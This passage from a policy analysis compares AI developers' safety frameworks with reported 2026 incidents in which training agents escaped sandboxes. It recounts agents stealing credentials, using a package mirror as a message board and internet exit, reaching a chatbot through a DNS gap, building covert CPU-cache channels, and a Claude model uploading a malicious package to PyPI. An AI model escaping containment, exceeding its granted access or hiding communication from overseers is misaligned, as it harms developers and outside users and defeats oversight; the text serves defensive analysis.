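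The requirements for accelerators could affect agents sooner. One is that accelerators should run only authorised code. An agent that writes its own GPU programs constantly produces new code, so it would need either separate hardware or a way to approve each program automatically. Another concern in the framework is attacks that combine individually authorised operations to extract data. One possible defence is for the accelerator's firmware to verify the order of operations as well as each operation.

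Existing chips fall short of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, for example, rely on a protected area of the server's CPU for memory isolation and code checks. The draft lists as open questions whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether such checks are practical for training.

### What the three laboratories require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that links safeguards to what their models can do. All three frameworks now cover the possibility of a model acting against its developer, but they differ in how much detail they give about the systems where models are trained.

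Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. The passage closest to addressing training environments is among the recommendations. To prevent sabotage, a developer's safety case is likely to need "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review", along with monitoring and evidence about the model's abilities and inclinations. The policy does not specify which systems to keep apart. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is also only a recommendation, for models that could help create new biological weapons or automate AI research.

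Anthropic's own plan for misaligned models is to describe its monitoring and the overall risk in regular Risk Reports. This may be more binding than it looks, because Anthropic's policy requires it either to keep its practices in line with what the reports describe or to report noteworthy changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on sandboxing in training and evaluations, so the company could still weaken its sandboxes but would have to disclose a significant change.

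To prevent opportunistic theft of weights, Anthropic suggests "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". A package mirror is one such control. It reduces the risk from malicious packages, but every sandbox needs to reach it, so the recommendation could lead to the kind of sharing that failed at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more detailed and came closest to anticipating the incident. It warns that a capable, autonomous model might bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services", undermining OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. For models with a High level of dangerous capability, it requires network segmentation, workload isolation and access limited to what each job needs.

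The measures most relevant to agents limit their access to the internet, credentials and the file system, and limit what they can leave behind. OpenAI presents these only as examples of how it might contain a misaligned model. The last limit fits the message board problem almost exactly, since the agents' notes stayed on the mirror after the sandboxes they were written in had gone.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, says more broadly that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Agents were already using the mirror to reach the internet two days before OpenAI (2026) announced the framework on 28 May. The sentence may still have been accurate, because the sandboxes did have restrictions and the mirror was a permitted exception, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that agents couldn't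 reach the internet.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out mitigations for Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Earlier versions used RAND's security levels to indicate how strongly to protect weights from theft, and dealt with deceptive models separately, mainly by automatically monitoring their reasoning. Version 3.1 adds a standard called Security Level 2+, which an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes as an improvement. Stronger protection for weights would help if an agent escaped its sandbox, but it doesn't determine which services the sandbox may contact.

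### When the requirements apply

Each laboratory bases its safeguards on how dangerous it judges a model to be. That judgement can come too late to guide them during training, because a model learns to use its environment in unintended ways while its developer is still finding out what it can do.

OpenAI's framework applies security controls during development once a model reaches the High level. In cybersecurity, that level includes models that can automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the mirror. But OpenAI's main capability tests take place before deployment, and the research model behind most of the July activity was never meant for release. The framework allows for tests during development if OpenAI expects a severe risk, and it also covers significant agents used only inside the company. Whether an experimental model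 in training counts as such an agent is open to interpretation.

OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model in fewer cases. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires them before large-scale internal deployment, but not specifically before training. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers them. A separate table of research categories mentions a report on misalignment safeguards for any High model, but as a "potential response" to growing autonomy.

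The strictest rule applies at Critical capability, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach this level in cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had introduced stricter controls and paused many Astra workloads, while others continued. A weakness of the rule is that OpenAI ends the halt by writing the standard it must then meet, and the framework sets no minimum for what that standard must contain.

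Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". This fits an AI assistant that helps researchers build the next model. An agent solving exercises in a sandbox isn't supposed to have such access, so the threshold might not apply to it until the sandbox had failed. The threshold also concerns sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Corrupting a training run or stealing a cluster's passwords might fall well short of that.

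OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is similarly high, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These thresholds make sense for deciding whether to release a model, but they are a poor guide to when a sandbox needs a separate network, because an ordinary isolation failure can do a lot of damage without reaching them.

### Outside checks

Anthropic must obtain a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance, can also request one. Not every report requires external review, but Anthropic says it is working towards regular external review.

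About once a year, a separate third party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, but does not check "substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without testing whether an agent could leave its sandbox. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, which contains these rules, as current.

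OpenAI requires regular independent security audits, and its Frontier Governance Framework mentions penetration tests, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. A SOC 2 Type II audit checks whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. It can reveal that administrators failed to review access rights, but it may not test how an agent could misuse a package mirror. OpenAI had these general measures in place in May 2026, and they did not prevent the takeover in July.

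In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work should give outsiders a much better view than a certificate does. It would be even more useful if at least one of them also tested the network around the sandboxes.

Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the company. The independent analysis of version 3.1 criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

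### The EU code and models that copy themselves

Unlike the laboratories' frameworks, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists sandboxes among its security measures. Developers of the most capable models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to guard against insider threats as well as outside attackers.

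According to ASIS International, an association for security professionals, the code requires developers to take four measures against insiders. They must check the backgrounds of people who could access unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, look for tampering in training data, and sandbox models to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to somewhere its developer does not control. By including sandboxing among these measures, the code treats the model as a potential insider.

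But sandboxing an agent's code is different from protecting the model's weights. To copy itself, an agent would have to reach an inference server or a store of checkpoints and then send out many gigabytes. A developer could make this nearly impossible and still leave agents able to steal credentials, exchange answers or read grading code. OpenAI's containers would probably have counted as sandboxes under the code, and agents did much of the early damage without leaving them.

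Another principle in the chapter could be stricter. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". As more developers put agents in microVMs on separate networks, a regulator could reasonably expect others to do the same. The requirement could then rise without anyone rewriting the code, but there could be long disputes over what the state of the art is.

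The code is voluntary, but it has more legal force than the laboratories' promises. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission could begin requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls on 2 August 2026. The takeover of OpenAI's cluster had ended two weeks before that date. The Act also exempts research and development on models before they reach the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act over a research model that its developer never planned to release.

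### Applying the frameworks to OpenAI's mirror

The table applies each framework to the shared mirror as if OpenAI had been following it in July 2026:

| Framework | Does it treat the model as a possible attacker? | Effect on the shared mirror |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's security levels | No | Forbidden at SL5 if the same network held weights; otherwise little or no effect |
| SL5 draft standard | Yes, as an insider | Live internet connection forbidden; sharing between sandboxes unclear |
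| Anthropic's policy | Yes, for sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Discouraged |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, mainly for models with High cybersecurity capability | Discouraged |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes, mainly through monitoring | Probably silent |
| EU code | Yes, as an insider | Discouraged |

OpenAI's framework is the hardest to classify. Its rule on limiting access would have forbidden the excessive permissions that helped agents take over the cluster, if OpenAI applied the rule to service accounts as well as staff. It is less clear whether the rule would have forbidden the shared login, because OpenAI meant the login only for downloading public packages, which every sandbox legitimately needed to do. It is also unclear whether the framework's call for workload isolation rules out a shared mirror, since OpenAI could have argued that each workload had its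 own container.

The frameworks mostly require a barrier around the agent without specifying what may pass through it. This is a serious omission because agents need packages, model outputs and sometimes web pages, each of which requires an opening in the barrier.

### Fixed designs or required outcomes

A framework could explicitly forbid such openings, but Anthropic's policy no longer lists the controls for each safety level, as earlier versions did. The current version calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and instead requires an argument that the risk is low.

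Rigid lists are a reasonable worry because they can become outdated or leave gaps. A standard that relied on error-correcting memory to stop Rowhammer would have been outdated within about a year. A rule that every agent needs its own microVM would have lasted longer, but it would not have stopped agents from using OpenAI's mirror.

Strict rules can also slow research. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the expense and delay came from changing a large system quickly after an incident, so a developer that built in the separation from the start would probably face less of both. Blocking internet access can still disrupt legitimate tasks, as Amazon's researchers found with their graders.

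If a framework requires only an outcome, an auditor may have nothing definite to check. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk mitigation "may be very different from another's". Two competent reviewers could read the same argument about sabotage and disagree, and neither could point to a rule the developer had broken. By contrast, anyone with access can test whether a sandbox can connect to the trainer.

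RAND studied how other high-risk industries, including nuclear power and health care, enforce security, and found that compliance depends on clear requirements, verification, enforcement and capable institutions. The laboratories' frameworks include some verification, and their requirements vary in clarity, but enforcement is largely up to the companies that wrote them.

Some rules are specific enough to test without prescribing a product. For example, a rule that sandboxes may not open connections to training hosts would apply equally to containers, microVMs and whatever replaces them. It concerns network layout, which changes more slowly than the software on the network. DeepSeek's design follows much the same principle, and the company still runs millions of sandboxes a day.

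OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* makes sandboxing the main safeguard during research. The company's August 2026 requirements also call for controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or other internal networks. An outside auditor could test this by taking administrator access to a package server and trying to reach a public website and a training host. In early July, OpenAI's mirror would have failed the public website part of the test, even after the rebuild.

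## How OpenAI rebuilt its training environment

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had removed its package mirror and moved agents' code into microVMs. These were emergency repairs, and the company spent the next four months on a proper replacement. It published a plan in August, paused training in September after another agent reached the internet, and announced in October that its frontier models would train offline. It also had its own models attack the new defences. The models broke out of the virtual machines and found routes to the internet through nearly all the remaining services.

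### The August plan

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August assumes that an agent will at some point take over a workload, a supporting service or a whole machine, possibly through a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI therefore plans several barriers, so that breaking one does not open the next. Most of them answer something that went wrong between May and July:

| Measure | Failure it answers |
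|---|---|
| High-risk or untrusted code runs only in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Agents broke out of their sandboxes on 9 July |
| Two separate layers of network controls, one around the sandbox and one around the cluster | The block on direct outbound traffic worked, but agents went around it through the mirror |
| OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces supporting services | Agents used the mirror as a message board and as an exit |
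| Workloads and services cannot change their own network boundaries | Agents with stolen cloud credentials created public load balancers |
| Staff can halt all evaluations of a given type at once | On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first stopped runs |

The network rule is the biggest change, because it also bars high-risk workloads from "transitive" access, meaning access through another system such as the mirror. These workloads may use only a service that supplies cached web content. In August, OpenAI still allowed some other research workloads, on a case-by-case basis, to fetch live pages through that service.

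OpenAI applies the sandbox rule both to code that agents write and to software that an agent could compromise through its output, which should include many graders and control loops. A developer that followed this rule would have to keep control loops out of the training program, as DeepSeek already does for other reasons.

OpenAI wants its barriers to be independent of each other, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting past each of two barriers. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is

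0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If both barriers depend on one administrator account, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing it, the total risk rises to about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from the account. In July, agents became administrators of a cluster and also obtained cloud credentials, so controls that could be changed with either kind of access would have offered little protection. The ban on altering network boundaries is therefore as important as the number of layers.

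The plan also includes decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automatic probes that check whether the controls still work. The probes are useful because, as OpenAI notes, several small, seemingly unrelated changes can open gaps in a secure system.

OpenAI monitors its agents with classifiers that examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that take more computation to run, which read the agent's actions and any reasoning it has written. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the on-call staff were free to let a suspicious run continue.

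### The DNS gap in September

On 20 September, an agent got past the new controls during ordinary training, according to *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. The agent, an internal research model, had to find information about a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it contacted an outside chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses.

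The task had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Neither did the one in May, when an agent without the documents for its spreadsheet started testing the package mirror. OpenAI's August plan reserves its strictest network rules for high-risk workloads, but an ordinary search task can become high-risk when the agent gets stuck.

The response was also slower than OpenAI had intended, although the monitoring had worked. 虎嗅's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site, reports that about two and a half hours passed between confirmation of the alert and the manual stop. That is five times the 30 minutes staff were allowed for the whole decision.

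OpenAI was still moving workloads to the new design in August, so the DNS gap may have come from the unfinished move rather than a flaw in the design. Either way, OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and inference in which its strongest model used tools for 11 days, until 1 October.

### An offline copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI described the next version of its training environment in a post on its website, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which covers both training and evaluation of its internal frontier models. The main change is that frontier models can no longer access the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

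Agents still have to learn to search and browse, so OpenAI collected and indexed a large amount of web content in advance. Agents search and read only these stored pages, which is safer than using the old WebCache because requests for stored pages do not reach a live site.

Sandboxes are now allowed to reach only offline resources, so agents have to install packages from a copy that OpenAI has already stored. If that copy is read-only, agents also can't use it to leave files for each other. A fixed collection of packages would have prevented both main uses of the old mirror, though someone has to choose the packages and update them regularly.

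Agents' code runs in a restricted container inside a microVM, so an agent must get through two barriers to reach the physical host. Limits on network and cloud access, along with monitoring, surround both barriers. A diagram reproduced by 机器之心 puts the live internet, other sandboxes and OpenAI's own infrastructure, which presumably includes the trainer, outside the sandbox's boundary. But that boundary shows what a sandbox may contact, not whether sandboxes and trainers run on separate machines or share storage and control planes.

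In November OpenAI also addressed the slow response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads in general, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the instruction, so stopping that quickly would have made little difference in September, when most of the delay came before the instruction. The automatic stop is the better remedy because nobody has to make a decision. But it depends on the monitor recognising the traffic, and even a fast stop can be too late to protect a password or signing key, which an agent can send out in less than a second. It would be more useful against a long attack like the one on Hugging Face.

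### Attacks by OpenAI's own models

OpenAI tested the new environment with two of its strongest models, GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an unnamed internal model. Each task was to reach the real internet, break through an internal security boundary, or contact another agent that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI also gave the models source code, configuration files and documentation for the systems they were attacking.

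The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. Marchand and colleagues let Claude Mythos Preview use 100 million tokens for each attempt to escape a container, so the tests used enough tokens for thousands of attempts of that length. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, put the cost at tens of millions of yuan, or several million dollars. This is expensive for a security test but much less than a frontier training run costs.

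**Escapes from virtual machines.** The models found several combinations of flaws that let them escape the container and the microVM and run code on the host. This is more serious than the escapes of 9 July, which apparently stopped at the virtual machine.

**Paths to the internet.** Even an offline environment needs some connected services so that staff can measure performance, collect logs and check identities. In nearly all of these services, the models found a flaw or a mistake in the settings that gave them limited internet access. 虎嗅 reports that in at least one case they did this after taking control of the host. The barriers were therefore less independent than OpenAI's plan required, because escaping one layer helped the models get through the next.

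**Messages between isolated tasks.** Two agents in separate microVMs on the same host used the processor's cache as a covert channel to exchange information, much as programs can on a shared GPU. They needed neither a network connection nor a file both could write to. Other pairs used delays in shared storage, competition for processor time, or a cache of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to 机器之心, most of these channels were slow and hard to use.

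The certificate cache belonged to the system that handles web pages. After OpenAI removed one shared service that carried messages between agents, its models found a way to pass messages through a service that remained. A read-only collection of web pages can still change in small ways as agents use it, for example by responding faster to a request that another agent has just made.

### What the tests say about training

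These tests were harder on the defences than ordinary training would be, because an agent in training isn't given its sandbox's source code or told to escape. But training involves far more agents, and some of them have shared what they learned. In July, agents also read nearly a thousand secrets inside OpenAI's cluster, so a developer can't count on its configuration staying private.

The messaging results are the weakest evidence of what agents would do unprompted. In most tests, OpenAI told the agents which kind of channel to use or gave them a way to encode the message. In one other test, it gave them only a broad list of weaknesses, and they worked out the channel and the encoding themselves. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* also stresses that the agents found these channels when asked to, and that researchers had already demonstrated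 cache channels between virtual machines in the cloud.

Two agents that have never communicated would normally struggle to agree on a code, but reinforcement learning could remove this obstacle. All the rollouts in a group run on nearly the same weights, so they would tend to choose the same convention, and training would spread that convention if it ever earned a reward. They also work on the same task, so one agent's answer is what another needs. This is a hypothesis that OpenAI's tests did not measure. An easy precaution would be to schedule attempts at the same task on different hosts, so that they don't share a processor cache.

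Network monitoring can't detect such a channel, but monitoring the agents' reasoning might, because one agent in the storage test openly compared its signal to an acoustic modem's. Monitoring their reasoning works only as long as agents write down what they are doing.

### Repairs and the restart

In response to the attacks, OpenAI patched software, tightened network rules and adjusted its monitoring. It also added checks for the route that started with an escape to the host. Software flaws are fairly easy to fix once found. Timing channels are harder to remove because they come from hardware that several sandboxes use at once. OpenAI can make them slower or easier to detect, but it can't remove them without ending that sharing.

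Training with tools resumed on 1 October, before OpenAI published the results. The case for restarting rests on stronger defences in several layers, not on evidence that agents can no longer escape. 虎嗅 points out that more capable models may find new flaws. Test results therefore go out of date, and the strongest model available has to repeat the tests before the next model starts training.

Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that a long-term aim. The containment tests would naturally belong in such a document. To judge them, a reader would need to know how often the attacks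 succeeded, how many flaws remained after the repairs, and what result would have stopped training from resuming, since a developer that sets no limit in advance can treat almost any result as good enough.

### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched an archive and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models included Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic reported the incidents on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) says the review covered more than 141,000 items.

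Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an evaluation environment that a third party ran. Axios describes the cause as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing partner, which suggests that neither had checked what the other was responsible for. A stronger virtual machine would not have helped, because the environment was connected to the internet. It might have helped to have a program in the sandbox try to reach an outside address before each run, and to start the evaluation only if the attempt failed. Amazon found its own missing network rule with a live check of this kind.

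On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to QbitAI, models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions over 10 rounds of these tests. Containment can't prevent this kind of failure, because the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 the internet access that it misused.

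Anthropic's response focused more on the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude ignored or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. Developers everywhere install Python packages from PyPI, and their mirrors copy from it, so a single upload could have affected people with no connection to the test.

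Anthropic also brought in METR to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI.

The finding about biased reasoning suggests a possible problem with OpenAI's offline web. A model that trains for millions of rollouts on stored copies of websites may learn that nothing it does online has consequences. If it later reaches the real internet, through a fault or after release, it might dismiss evidence that a site is real even more readily. No published experiment appears to have tested this. Developers could do so by training one model on stored pages and another on live pages, then comparing how they behave in a harmless simulation that contains clues about whether its sites are real.

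### Whether a sandbox can be enough

Soon after the September escape, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), in which he presents himself as a referee of other people's arguments. He starts with the poor record of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and adds that outside investigators keep finding more traces of agents on public websites.

Much of Green's evidence concerns how people ran the systems. He criticises OpenAI for ignoring early warnings and for rebuilding the mirror in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. An optimist could reply that a well-maintained sandbox has hardly been tried, and a pessimist that large organisations always make such mistakes and agents now find them faster than staff do.

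OpenAI's attack results support the more pessimistic view, at least for virtual machines. An expert view reported by The Stack was that microVMs make escape much harder but not impossible. Trail of Bits concludes that nobody can still assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. It recommends treating such agents like an advanced persistent threat, a term for skilled attackers who pursue one target over a long period. OpenAI's models escaped in several ways, although they had help from the source code. The results also show that sandboxes and supporting services can be weak at the same time.

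An air gap would go further by leaving no network connection between the training systems and the outside world. IST's draft for the highest security level comes close to this. An air gap doesn't require defenders to find every flaw. An agent could take over every machine on the network and still be unable to attack a company like Hugging Face, unless it found another way to carry data out.

OpenAI says complete physical isolation (an air gap) is not feasible at present, because it needs outside services to run and monitor its experiments. Some of its research clusters also run in a public cloud, which customers control over a network. This is a reasonable objection for OpenAI's current systems, but a weaker one for systems a developer could build. The outside services are the main obstacle to an air gap, but they are also the strongest reason to want one, because services of the same kind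 gave the attacking models internet access.

The three groups of results also show what each approach would leave unsolved:

| Result of the attacks | Stronger sandboxes | An air gap | Fewer shared machines and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape to the host | Make it rarer | Keeps the agent on the training network, possibly near the weights | Limits what the agent finds there |
| Internet access through supporting services | Help where only the host can use the service | Prevents it, if all the services move inside | Leaves fewer routes |
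| Messages between tasks | Have little effect on timing channels | Has no effect | Prevents channels that need the same host or service |

An air gap mainly protects outsiders. An escaped agent inside the gap could still harm the developer by altering grading code, damaging a training run or passing answers to other agents. Messages between agents can also carry instructions. Green mentions evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on prompts that copy themselves from one model to the next, although nobody has yet seen this outside a test. Such a prompt could reach many agents in an air-gapped cluster with one shared cache.

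A developer that can't build an air gap may get much of the benefit of one by changing which machine opens each connection. A sandbox host that sends its logs to an outside service needs a route to the internet. It doesn't need one if a collector inside the cluster fetches the logs and a separate machine passes them on. DeepSeek applies a similar rule to commands, which only the trusted side can start. The collector could still have flaws, and it would handle data from hosts that an agent may control, but OpenAI could concentrate its testing on one such machine instead of a dozen services.

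### The cost to research

The new safeguards have slowed OpenAI's research considerably. After the July incident, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. The 11-day pause in September covered different work. In August, OpenAI had yet to move many tasks involving Astra to the stricter environment, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

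OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. Amazon's sandboxes cost no more than 4% as much as its GPUs. These percentages have different bases, but monitoring agents closely seems to cost more than isolating them well. A developer with a limited budget should probably fix its network first, because a tighter boundary also leaves less to monitor.

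A less obvious drawback of the offline web is that stored pages go out of date, and an agent can't practise on a live site that changes in response to what it does. OpenAI gives up some realism for safety, which is sensible for models that have not finished their alignment training.

Pages missing from the offline web could also cause the behaviour it is meant to contain. Agents at OpenAI usually began to probe their surroundings when they could not finish a task, and a search task is impossible if the page with the answer was never stored. OpenAI listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face incident. Designers can check that each answer is in the collection before they use a task, and they can let an agent report that a task is impossible without losing reward, provided the report is honest and correct. Both measures would disrupt training far less than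 another pause.
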